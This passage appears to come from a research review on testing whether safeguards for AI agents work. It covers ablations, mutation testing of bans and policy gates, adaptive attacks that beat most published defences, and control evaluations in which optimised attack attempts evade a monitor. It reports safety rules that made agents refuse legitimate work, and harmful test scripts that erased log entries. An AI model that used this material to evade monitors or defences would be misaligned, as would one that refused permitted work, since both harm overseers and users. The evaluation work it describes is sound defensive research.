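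The average also combines very different results for different models. Unsafe runs fell from 9.6% to 4.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only from 16.8% to 14.0% with GPT-5.3. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the simpler check on the agent's text alone did better than the full safeguard (2.4% unsafe against 6.0%), apparently because this model seldom acts after refusing in words. It isn't clear which part of the safeguard reduces unsafe runs, because adding plan revision to the review of tool requests made no significant difference (p = 0.614).

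The false-block rate was only 1.7%, and task completion barely changed. The paper's text reports completion at 70–71% and a figure caption reports it at 34–38%, but it is stable in both.

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) found an even smaller effect. They took 40 desktop tasks that an agent could already do and changed the environment so that an easy shortcut would cause damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also holds unrelated history that should stay. The best guardrail they tried had classified 79.9% of isolated actions correctly. On the 45 altered tasks, the agent finished 28 safely both with and without the guardrail, while unsafe completions fell from 17 without it to 15 with it. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe.

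A test with 45 tasks can miss a moderate effect, but the guardrail's accuracy on isolated actions clearly didn't carry over to whole tasks. This was partly because the isolated actions were easier. The guardrail scored 0.80 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that weighs each category of action equally, but no guardrail in the study scored above 0.48 on actions from the altered tasks, which had misled the agent too.

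### Harm prevented and work lost

One of the larger effects came from plain written instructions. *AgentGuard* distilled 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. The agent loads the relevant rules before it acts, but no code enforces them. The test used 100 new tasks, each with one step intended to make the agent fail, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The agent behaved abnormally in 207 of 300 runs without the rules and 80 of 300 with them, an absolute effect of 42.3 percentage points and a relative effect of 61%. These rules were load-bearing even though written rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

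The agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the runs with the rules and in none of the runs without them. Even so, the number of fully successful runs, with no abnormal behaviour and all feasible work done, rose from 65 without the rules to 105 with them.

Three reviewers then judged what the rules had done in each of the 300 guarded runs:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
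| Safety gain, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no safety gain | 25 |
| New unsafe behaviour | 6 |
| New unsafe behaviour and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The headline comparison of 129 safety gains against 32 adverse effects understates the harm, because 29 of the runs with safety gains also lost legitimate work. In total, 55 runs lost legitimate work.

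These are judgements about individual runs, and nobody can observe how a particular guarded run would have gone without the rules. The comparison of 207 with 80 doesn't have that problem. But the same reviewers labelled those runs, and they could tell which runs had the rules because the rules appeared in the records. The 69% rate of abnormal runs without the rules is weak evidence about ordinary use, since every task contained a trap.

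### The same safeguard with another model or threat

A safeguard's measured effect depends on the model and the threat it is tested with. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as operators in simulated control rooms while an attacker tries to mislead them. Under the same attack conditions, one set of guardrails cut attack success by 16.7 points when the agents used GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. A possible explanation is that the guardrails check for structured output, such as formal action requests, and the Claude agents wrote more of their harmful turns in ordinary prose.

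*MAS-Guard* (2026) studied safeguards for groups of agents. Checks in code on message routing, format and permitted capabilities, the kind that worked so well for Hong and colleagues, reduced attack success only from 27.1% to 26.4%, presumably because few of the attacks needed to break the rules that the code enforced. Protections around each agent brought it down to 7.8%, and checks on the meaning of messages between agents lowered it further, to 5.1%.

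Wu and colleagues show most clearly that whether a safeguard is load-bearing can depend on the threat. They study agents that work in a loop, finding and completing one task after another without supervision. They tested four layers of conventional safeguards, which start afresh with each task, against two groups of attacks. In the first group, the evidence of an attack was visible within a single task, and the safeguards cut the number of suspect irreversible actions from 3.07 per ten-task episode to 0.08. Detecting the second group required records that the safeguards didn't keep, such as whether someone had already rejected the same piece of work. Those attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time with or without the safeguards.

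An airline would judge its agent's safeguards excellent if it tested only on the first group, and useless if it tested only on the second. The design also can't show whether a restriction works if no task triggers it, a gap that mutation testing addresses.

### Removing one layer at a time

Wu and colleagues' own system, LoopHarness, adds five modules that keep their records from one task to the next. One checks incoming work, one protects the agent's memory from tampering, one decides whether to accept a task's outcome, one keeps a running risk score, and one, the governor, restricts or halts the agent. With all five in place, attack success on the second group fell to 0.1%, and the agent completed 96.9% of the harmless tasks, compared with 97.4% with no safeguards.

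The researchers then removed the modules one at a time. Each removal raised the success rate of one family of attacks by 96.0 to 97.5 percentage points. The increases were this large partly because the researchers had aimed each family at a particular module. Across all five families, most single removals raised attack success to about 20%, because the remaining modules still stopped the other four. The experiment shows that each module stops the attacks aimed at it, but real attacks may not fall into families that each match one module.

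Removing the governor had an effect that the researchers had not predicted. Attacks aimed at the risk score succeeded 97.0% of the time, up from zero, even though the score was still running, because the score only records danger and the governor acts on it. Attackers could also use the score against the agent's owner. In every episode of a separate test, an attack intended only to push the score up and keep it there prevented the agent from finishing all its work.

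The risk score and the governor depend on each other, whereas the airline's read-only login and its gate are redundant. Suppose an unprotected agent makes a wrong booking change in 10% of cases:

| Layers in place | Wrong changes if either layer is enough | Wrong changes if each layer needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0% | 0% |
| Only one | 0% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

Removing a redundant layer from a fully protected agent changes nothing, but adding the same layer to an unprotected agent gives full protection. The results are reversed for a layer that depends on others, since removing it eliminates the protection and adding it alone does nothing. So the effects of single removals can't be added up to give the effect of the whole set, and a layer that looks useless in one experiment may look essential in another. Testing every combination would show how the layers interact,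 but five layers have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and each needs its own set of runs.

Safeguard layers are often partly redundant. If two layers miss fractions $q_1$ and $q_2$ of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they miss $q_1 q_2$. Yang tested this on 560 harmful actions. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% and a model-based judge missed 10.5%, so with independent errors they would together miss 1.4%. They missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. Adding the second judge cut misses by only half, compared with about 90% if the judges' errors had been independent.

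Improving one layer may add nothing to the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate on its own from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses. When the rule layer was combined with any three of the judges, the extra rules caught nothing new because the judges were already stopping those actions.

Fixed rules don't always make up for the judges' shared errors. The original rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they hadn't been written for. Yang also stresses that finding no correlation between rules and judges doesn't prove they are independent, and a formal test failed to establish independence.

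Judges may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studied several defences around a single model, attributes 71% of the association between their failures to the difficulty of the cases. Yang's estimates for judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protective layers of agent systems fail independently enough to provide real assurance when combined.

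### What a test with no failures proves

Some safeguards don't fail at all in testing. LoopHarness stopped all 485 attacks in a set based on tasks that the researchers had kept aside. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

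$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. A run of 300 clean trials is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%. For an airline agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day, that would be 100 failures a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this bound, and puts the exact requirement for a 1% rate at 299 trials. Small tests establish very little, as *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows by calculating exact upper limits of 13.9% for no events in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54.

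The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. The 485 attacks on LoopHarness were five kinds of attack on each of 97 sets of tasks. If all 485 were independent, the upper bound is about 0.6%. If the five attacks on the same set tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 97 trials, and the bound is about 3%.

Developers' reports raise the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how several of them count attempts. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, another from a set of tasks with 30 attempts each, and a third from tasks with 5 to 30 attempts each. None of these counts can simply be used as $n$. A reported rate of 0% may not mean there were no failures, since two in a thousand also rounds to 0%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds for agents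 that get several attempts at a task, but warns that the bounds hold only under assumptions that audits don't test.

Even a correct bound applies only to cases like those tested. Three hundred conversations about baggage without a failure provide almost no evidence of how the agent handles refunds, and three hundred with honest customers provide little evidence of how it handles fraud.

Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing clean results, because a test too small to provide much evidence about rare harms can still be informative about frequent ones. If a test of 520 prompts produces no failures, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 towards a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%.

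The zero that Hong and colleagues report, by contrast, follows from the logic of the code, so it holds for any number of runs as long as the checks are correct and every request passes through them.

### Failures over many tasks

The chance of at least one failure grows over a series of tasks, just as it does over an attacker's repeated tries. Wu and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that is 95% effective on each task. Its chance of failing at least once in $N$ tasks is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 49% for 13 tasks and 51% for 14.

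The calculation assumes that every task has the same 5% chance of failure, whatever happened on earlier tasks. Wu and colleagues call the constant rate a modelling assumption and say that it is wrong for a fixed rule, which blocks the same attack every time. Their measurements don't fit a constant rate either. With the conventional safeguards, attacks from the first group succeeded in 2.9% of five-task episodes and 6.2% of both ten-task and twenty-task episodes. A constant rate that matched the first figure would have produced about 11% in twenty-task episodes.

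At a failure rate of 5% per task, 14 tasks produce 0.7 failures on average, whether or not the failures are independent. Independence does affect how the failures are distributed across users. If they all come from one unusual type of request, most users will never see a failure and a few will see the same one repeatedly. The formula then overstates how many users are affected and understates how often some of them see failures. Neither calculation covers an adaptive attacker, who searches for the requests that get through.

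### Tests by the people who built the safeguard

Most of these experiments were run by the safeguard's own developers. *RAIL Guard* comes from the company that makes the product, and Wu and colleagues designed both LoopHarness and the attacks on it. This can favor the safeguard even when the developers are honest, because they choose the tasks, the definition of harm and the baseline, and they know what their safeguard is good at.

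Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan provide a rare comparison between developers' own test of a guardrail and an outside test. The guardrail, DeAction, checks an agent's actions before they run. It reportedly reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers published with it. With the same underlying model, it reached 58% on Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's benchmark, where it recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions. The two benchmarks use different categories, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to DeAction being tested on its developers' own benchmark.

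Developers do sometimes publish results that count against them. Wu and colleagues reported their failed prediction about the governor, and *AgentGuard* describes unnecessary refusals as the main problem its rules introduced. Repeating experiments would be a stronger check, but it is expensive. A single run of one benchmark cost Hong and colleagues about $80, which limited how many models and repetitions they could afford. Wu and colleagues ran each of their main comparisons once, with one assignment of models to roles. The results in *RAIL Guard* and *NRT-Bench* changed so much from one model to another that a buyer who plans to use a different model can't assume the published effect will hold for that model.

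## Mutation testing, which breaks a restriction to see whether the tests notice

Running an agent with and without a restriction reveals nothing about the restriction if no task triggers it, which is a reason to check the tests themselves. In mutation testing, engineers copy the system, introduce one small fault into the copy, such as a missing ban, and rerun the tests. If no result changes, the tests would also miss that fault if someone introduced it by accident.

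### One fault at a time

Computer scientists invented mutation testing to measure how good the tests of ordinary programs were. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. They call a faulty copy of the program a mutant, and say that a set of tests kills the mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original.

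In one of their examples, the fault turns an "and" into an "or". Suppose the airline's code shows a booking only if the customer has logged in and is named on the ticket. With "or", any customer who has logged in can see any booking. A test in which a passenger logs in and looks up her own flight gives the same result in both versions, so it misses the fault. It would detect the fault if she asked for a stranger's booking instead.

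The mutation score is the share of detectable mutants that the tests notice:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants noticed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

An equivalent mutant differs from the original in its text but behaves identically on every input, so no test can detect it. For example, a policy may give refusals precedence over permissions when two rules conflict. If no two rules can apply to the same request, reversing that precedence changes nothing. No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Testers therefore have to inspect the surviving mutants by hand or leave some equivalent ones in the count of undetected changes, which makes the tests look worse than they are.

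A real system can go wrong in far more ways than anyone can try. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that testers can save work because tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. Jia and Harman describe an experiment by Offutt that supports it for small programs. Tests designed to detect every mutant with one fault also detected more than 99% of mutants with two or three. Mutation testing also assumes that programmers are competent, so their programs are nearly right and the real faults are small.

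### Faults in access rules

*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) applies mutation testing to the rules that decide who may do what with which data. It defines 11 kinds of fault for policies written in XACML, a standard language for such rules. Some make a rule apply to every request or to none, one turns a permission into a refusal or the reverse, and others change how the policy settles conflicts between rules. Martin and Xie introduced these faults into 11 policies, five of them from a system for managing digital archives, and produced 906 mutants.

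The researchers compared three ways to choose test requests. Fifty random requests detected 47% of the mutants in an average policy. A smaller selection that exercised the same rules detected 38%. Requests generated by a program that analyses the policy detected 59%, even though they exercised 98.6% of the rules on average. Exercising a rule is therefore much easier than detecting that it is wrong. For instance, if two rules both refuse a request, it is still refused when one of them breaks.

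These scores may be somewhat low, because Martin and Xie did not remove possible equivalent mutants, which are changes that don't affect behavior. The tests detected fewer than 11% of the changes to how rules combine, and some of those changes may have had no effect. An analysis tool flagged less than 1% of all mutants as possibly equivalent, but it could not handle every kind of fault.

### Bans in a team of agents

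An ordinary update to an agent system can remove a ban. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) examined whether typical tests would detect the loss. They used ten workflows built with OpenAI's software kit for agents, each dividing a job among several agents. In total, the workflows had 49 agents, 47 tools and 248 pairs of an agent and a tool it must not call.

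One workflow closely resembles the airline's help page. A triage agent receives each request and hands it to a specialist. One specialist answers common questions with a lookup tool, and the other can change a passenger's seat. With three agents and two tools there are six possible pairs. Two are allowed and four are forbidden, including the pair of the question-answering agent and the seat-changing tool. The researchers' 14 kinds of fault produced 35 mutants of this workflow:

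| What the fault changes | Mutants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs between agents | 11 | Triage can no longer reach the question-answering agent |
| Tools | 10 | The lookup tool returns an error |
| Bans | 10 | The question-answering agent may now change seats |
| Agents and their instructions | 4 | An agent loses its instructions |

Across the ten workflows, the 14 kinds of fault produced 1,873 mutants. To limit the cost, the researchers capped the number of each kind and ran 1,084. They ran each prompt three times on the original and three times on the mutant. They counted a prompt as detecting the fault if at least two of the mutant's three runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. The whole study took 29,601 runs.

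The researchers used three criteria for a difference:

- **Structure:** the agents used different tools, made different handoffs or ran into different bans.
- **Outcome:** the agent refused a request that it had previously completed, or the reverse, or took its steps in a different order.
- **Safety:** an agent successfully made a call that the original workflow forbids.

The criteria detect different faults. If the triage agent loses its handoff to the question-answering agent, it tells the customer that no such agent is available, which changes both structure and outcome. If the lookup tool returns an error, the agent may still call the same tool but fail to answer, which changes only the outcome. If the question-answering agent gains permission to change seats, both may stay the same. In the original workflow the agent reports that the tool is forbidden, but in the mutant it sometimes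 changes the seat.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh compared four sets of tests, all selected from the same prompts. A language model wrote one prompt for each element of a workflow, such as a handoff, a permitted tool or a forbidden pair. One set imitated a developer's quick check of the agents nearest the entry point. Another was a random tenth of the prompts. The task-success set had one prompt to reach each agent and, if the agent had any permitted tools, one to make it use one. The reference set had every prompt, including a direct attempt at each forbidden call. For the customer-service workflow, the reference set had 13 prompts and the task-success set had five.

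| Tests | Structure (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Random tenth | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Task success | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Every prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The safety column covers the 177 mutants that let a forbidden call through. In 116 of them, the fault turned a ban into a permission, and in the other 61 it redirected an existing permission to a forbidden tool. The three ordinary sets missed between 78 and 106 of the 177.

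Tests of task success miss a removed ban because removing it gives the agent an extra ability without breaking any existing one. A customer who asks about baggage gets the right answer whether or not the question-answering agent can change seats, so the test passes. To detect the fault reliably, a test has to include a request to that agent for a seat change and check that none happens. The ordinary sets detected a removed ban mostly when the agent used the forbidden tool unprompted. The random set probably also contained some direct tests of bans, since forbidden pairs account for 248 of the 403 elements it was drawn from.

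The ordinary tests' scores therefore depend partly on bad behaviour by the model. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that a model that never attempted a forbidden action unprompted would reduce those scores to zero. A team that switched to a better-behaved model could have more trouble noticing a missing ban, and might learn of it only when somebody manipulated the agent into making the forbidden call.

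### How far to trust the percentages

The ordinary tests were least likely to detect faults that deleted a ban without adding a permission, catching only 19% to 28% of them under the outcome criterion. Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe this fault as broadening what the agent can do, but under their own definition the agent still can't call the tool, because it has no permission to use it. None of the 126 mutants of this kind let a forbidden call through. The low detection rate therefore doesn't measure lost protection, because the deleted ban was redundant, like the airline's gate when the agent's login can only read bookings.

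The reference set scores perfectly by construction, because it contains all the prompts and the researchers counted a mutant as detectable only if at least one relevant prompt revealed it. This rule also excludes some real faults from the safety count. Of the 126 mutants that turned a ban into a permission, the count leaves out ten because they were never counted as producing a forbidden call, even though the ban was gone.

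All the runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The three ordinary sets were simple stand-ins for common practice, not tests that any company uses. They also had far fewer prompts than the reference set, which explains part of the gap. Still, the results may make the ordinary sets look better than they would in practice, because the study compared full records of which tools each agent called. A company that checked only the final answer would miss any forbidden call that left the answer unchanged.

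Other models and real test suites would probably give different percentages. The explanation for the missed bans should apply more widely, since it depends on the requests in the tests and not on the model.

### A policy gate with 50 faults

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) examines one policy gate in more depth. Jing, an independent researcher, built it to decide whether an agent's commands may run on a Linux computer. Other software first turns each command into a structured description of the action, the files it affects, their actual locations and the program that would run. The gate applies seven rules to this description and then allows the command, refuses it or refers it to a person.

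Jing first gave the gate 61 fixed cases with recorded correct answers. The gate got all 61 right in two rounds, one with and one without a declaration of which files the agent meant to affect. The usual bound on the failure rate after zero failures does not apply, because the cases were hand-picked rather than sampled from real use. A gate could also score 61 out of 61 because its author had adjusted the rules to fit those cases.

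Jing made 50 mutants of the gate to find out what the tests would miss. The tests included the 61 cases, 13 supplementary ones, the gate's 49 built-in tests, three cases of deliberate failure and 17 checks on the reasons the gate gave. They detected 46 of the mutants (92%). The other four mutants were faulty but would also have passed all 61 cases.

Three of the four survivors revealed gaps in the test cases:

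- One had an incomplete list of privileged commands, and no case depended on the missing entry.
- Another chose differently between overlapping areas of the file system, and no case had a different answer as a result.
- A third failed to follow links when it interpreted the agent's declaration, and no declaration in the tests contained a link.

The fourth surviving mutant ignored a signal that a command had expanded to cover several files. Whether the tests caught it depended on which files were in the test directory. When Jing deleted one decoy file, the tests caught this mutant too and the score rose to 94%, although the gate and the test cases had not changed. A mutation score therefore needs a record of the test environment, because a two-point difference between scores may come from the environment alone.

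### Reasons and positive controls

An earlier round of Jing's tests checked only whether the gate allowed, referred or refused each command. Six mutants survived because they changed the gate's stated reason but not its decision. After Jing added checks on the reasons, the tests detected five of the six.

A wrong reason can matter even when the decision is right. If two rules refuse the same command and one breaks, the other still refuses it, so a test that checks only decisions will pass. The stated reason may be the only sign that a rule has stopped working. Jing found a case where a change that seemed to fix a decision had corrected only the reason, because two rules were already producing the same decision. But a changed reason can also be harmless, so the 92% is not purely a measure of how well the tests detect lost protection.

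A broken check that never reports a fault looks the same as a working check with no faults to report. A positive control is a case where the tester already knows what a working check should find. Jing made two changes that altered only the wording of a reason. The decisions stayed the same, as expected, and exactly one reason check caught each change. This showed that those checks could detect something the decision tests could not.

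Jing also added a valid request, which the software had to accept, to every set of deliberately malformed ones. Without this positive control, software that refused everything would have passed.

The test setup needs the same scrutiny. At one point Jing's gate appeared to let a harmful command through, and its score on the fixed cases fell from 61 to 59. The gate had not changed, but an earlier run without the gate had damaged the test environment, and the usual reset had not fully repaired it. Once Jing restored the environment, the score went back to 61.

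*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a similar problem in a study of software written by AI agents. The researchers ran each test on a program known to be correct and set aside any test that failed there. They set aside 323 tests written by AI verifiers, but 282 of those had failed only because the researchers' own software ran them incorrectly. The mistake came to light when a coding agent, told that its program had failed, replied that the tests had been called without the inputs they needed.

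### Whether the gate is consulted

A gate that decides correctly still prevents nothing if commands can bypass it, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder called for complete mediation. In an ablation, Jing therefore connected the gate to the software that runs commands and tried 65 scripts, 57 harmful and eight harmless.

Without the gate, 25 of the 57 harmful scripts had their intended effect, and the other 32 had no recorded effect. With the gate, none of the 57 succeeded, and all eight harmless scripts ran. The gate therefore reduced the recorded success rate of harmful scripts by 44 percentage points, a relative reduction of 100%. The 25 may be an undercount because two scripts tampered with the experiment's own log, which was in a folder that the monitoring did not cover, and one of them erased 47 earlier entries.

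How Jing connected the gate mattered as much as the gate's rules. An agent can ask to run a script by naming the file that contains it, and a gate that received only the name would have no information about what the script does. Jing therefore gave the gate the script's contents and the folder it would run in.

The setup also affected false blocks. Jing blocked only the commands that the gate refused and let through those it would have referred to a person. None of the eight harmless scripts were blocked. Blocking referred commands too would have stopped all eight, because the gate referred even comments and other standard lines that the test generator had added. With those lines removed, this stricter setting also blocked none. However, zero false blocks in eight trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

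Jing gave the same policy to AppArmor, an access control system that comes with many versions of Linux. Eight of the 25 harmful effects still occurred. One reason is that a program with permission to write to an area can also destroy what is in it.

### Who chooses the faults

Jing wrote the gate's rules, the test cases and the mutants, and acknowledges that all three may share a blind spot. If Jing overlooked a danger, the rules would omit it, no test would cover it and no mutant would reveal the gap.

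A study of a different kind of checker shows how much the choice of faults can matter. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (*TEXT2NGAC*, 2026) used language models to turn written access policies into formal rules, and built a verifier to catch mistakes in those rules. They tested the verifier by planting faults in the rules. It missed every mutant that contained an invented permission, because it derived its tests from sentences in the original policy, and no sentence corresponded to such a permission. After the researchers changed the verifier to require a source sentence for every permission, it caught all of these mutants. The improved verifier caught 915 of 918 mutants overall (99.7%).

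However, the 99.7% applies only to faults that the researchers had designed to match the verifier's own checks. For a fairer test, they added four kinds of fault based on mistakes their language models had made. The verifier caught between 97% and 99% of three kinds but only 9% of the fourth, in which a permission for one item becomes a permission for the whole category that contains it. For instance, a user who should have access to a patient's ID number gets access to the full record, including the password and security question. The resulting rule usually passes the verifier's checks because it is well formed, conflicts with nothing and cites a real sentence.

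It can help to have a different person or program write the tests than the one that wrote the system. In Sion and April's study, a coding agent built three small web services and wrote tests for them. The researchers then planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services. The agent's own tests caught 85% of the faults on average, and tests by a second copy of the same model caught 95%. The second copy wrote its first tests from the specification alone and added more after reading the agent's program, but it never saw the agent's conversation or tests. The agent had often implemented a subtle requirement correctly but written no test for it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

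The advantage came from 11 of the 46 faults. The agent's own tests did better on one, and the other 34 showed no difference. A model from another company caught only 85%, so using a different supplier did not help here, though the study compared only one pair of models.

### What a high score is worth

A mutation score helps to answer a question raised by the accident cases: how likely is it that a broken safeguard would pass its tests? If the planted faults resemble the real ones and the score is $s$, a broken safeguard passes with probability $1-s$. For the buyer in the earlier example, who starts at 50% and knows that a sound safeguard always passes, the confidence after a pass is

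$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+(1-s)} = \frac{1}{2-s}.$$

A pass raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to 69% at the 56% detection rate that Kahani and Bagherzadeh measured for the best of their ordinary test sets, and to 93% at Jing's 92%. For the fault that Habib and colleagues' verifier caught only 9% of the time, a pass raises it to 52%.

The condition about resemblance is hard to check. Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite studies of ordinary programs which found that mutation scores are a useful guide to how well tests detect real faults, but nobody has yet shown the same for the restrictions on AI agents.

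A high score is evidence that the tests would notice if one of the planted faults appeared in the safeguard, which is valuable when a team updates its agents often. It is not evidence that the intact safeguard is good enough, because testers use the intact version as the standard for judging the mutants. In an early paper on the method, *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) concluded only that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning not even close to correct.

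A policy can be far from correct because its author overlooked a whole type of harm, as with the airline policy that has no rule about date changes. Breaking the existing rules one at a time would not reveal that one is missing.

Jing's gate shows that the gap can be real. Besides the fixed cases, Jing tried 216 commands adapted from an earlier Windows study. Jing predicted that the gate would allow none that it should refuse, but it allowed 30. Jing attributed 20 of these to problems with the adapted cases, such as a test that left out the document containing the attack. The other ten arose because the Windows system protected certain files by name, while this gate protects files by location. An earlier version had allowed 42, partly because of a fault that the passing tests had not caught. A malformed command could leave the gate with nothing to judge, and the gate then let the command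 through.

A mutation score also doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. A test can detect a missing ban by requesting the forbidden action directly, even if the agent would never take that action in deployment. The ban may then be decorative even though the tests are good.

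## Tests against attackers and uncooperative models

A safeguard whose parts all work may still fail against deliberate attempts to bypass it, and the usual way to test this is to attack it. The adversary is an outsider in some tests and the model inside the agent in others. The result depends heavily on how capable the adversary is.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

In the easiest test, the tester runs a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier systems and reports the share that get past the safeguard. Anyone can repeat this test, but it tends to overstate protection. Developers often build safeguards using the same known attacks, so a safeguard may recognise those and miss new ones. Real attackers will also try something else when their first attempt fails. In an adaptive attack, the tester imitates this by designing the attack for the particular safeguard and revising it after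 each failure.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences for language models against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in these tests the rate was above 90% for most of the defences. The attacks came from automated search programs and more than 500 participants in an online competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, in case some had only fooled the scoring software.

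Some of the comparisons used the same benchmark for fixed and adaptive attacks, so easier tasks can't explain the gap. On a benchmark of agents with tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rework the text given to the model, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which trains the model on known attacks, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

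These figures put an upper limit on how much load the defences carry, even where nobody measured the same attack on an unprotected model. The harm rate without a defence can't exceed 100%, so the relative effect can't exceed $1 - p_1$, where $p_1$ is the rate with the defence. A defence that adaptive attacks beat 95% of the time removes at most 5% of the harm from attackers of that kind. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a classifier that held out better than most, so its relative effect could be up to 29%.

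Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks either. Layers whose errors are independent on ordinary cases can still fail together under an adaptive attack, because the attacker looks for cases that every layer misses.

What the attacker knows also matters. One defence relied partly on outsiders not knowing how it worked. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but the developer of a product that thousands of people can examine shouldn't count on keeping its design secret.

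Surviving an adaptive attack is better evidence than surviving a fixed list of attacks, but it isn't proof. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer who had tried only the automated search would have thought the remaining 31% safe. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test of this kind can show only that a strong attempt to break a defence failed, never that the defence is robust.

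Repeated attempts can help even an attacker who learns nothing from failure, but how much they help depends on how the defence's failures are spread across targets. Suppose a defence lets through 10% of first attempts. If every target has the same independent 10% chance of falling on each try, ten tries will succeed against $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of targets. If the defence always fails on a tenth of the targets and never on the rest, ten tries will still succeed against only 10%. The single-attempt success rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show how quickly protection falls with repeated attempts. To measure that, testers have to attack the same targets repeatedly and report the success rate after different numbers of attempts.

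### Six guardrails under five attacks

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* compares six guardrails on an agent that controls a simulated household robot. The researchers gave the agent 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and disguised them with five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as the agent's model and no guardrail, the dangerous outcome occurred in 47.7% of cases. With three of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard and RoboGuard, the average fell to between 19.6% and 34.1%, depending on the guardrail and its settings, a relative reduction of 29% to 59%.

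The averages hide large differences between attacks. Two of the guardrails, when they checked only the text of each instruction, had almost the same average but very different weak points:

| Guardrail | Hazards, one template attack | Hazards, one automated attack | Hazards, average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 49.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.4% | 9.7% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard | 5.7% | 35.4% | 19.7% |

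Testing with only the template attack would favour EMBGuard, and testing with only the automated attack would strongly favour Llama Guard. An attacker who could try both would use whichever worked better against the guardrail in place.

RoboGuard's results are harder to interpret. The study reports that RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the dangerous episodes, yet hazards fell by 24 percentage points. Interventions in the other 18% can't account for the whole drop. RoboGuard can send a plan back for revision, and the study may have counted some revised plans as passing without intervention.

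The researchers also gave the agent 300 safe instructions to measure false blocks, task completion and delay. No guardrail was best at all three of protection, usability and speed. Guardrails made only of fixed rules added almost no delay, trained classifiers added a modest amount, and guardrails that called a language model added the most. Extra information didn't always help. When EMBGuard received the robot's camera image as well as the instruction, hazards rose from 19.7% to 32.4%, perhaps because the image diluted the warning signs in the text.

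None of the five attacks was adaptive in the sense that Nasr and colleagues recommend. The two automated ones searched for wording that worked on a model, without adjusting to the guardrail. A determined attacker would therefore probably face less protection than was measured.

### Control evaluations

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. Testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side goal, then measure how often the safeguards miss its attempts at the side goal. If the safeguards pass, their owner doesn't need to know whether the model is trustworthy, which nobody can reliably determine.

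The argument works only if the simulated attempts are at least as good as a hostile model's real ones. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) that the miss rate of a monitor OpenAI formerly used ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending only on how far they had optimised the simulated attempts.

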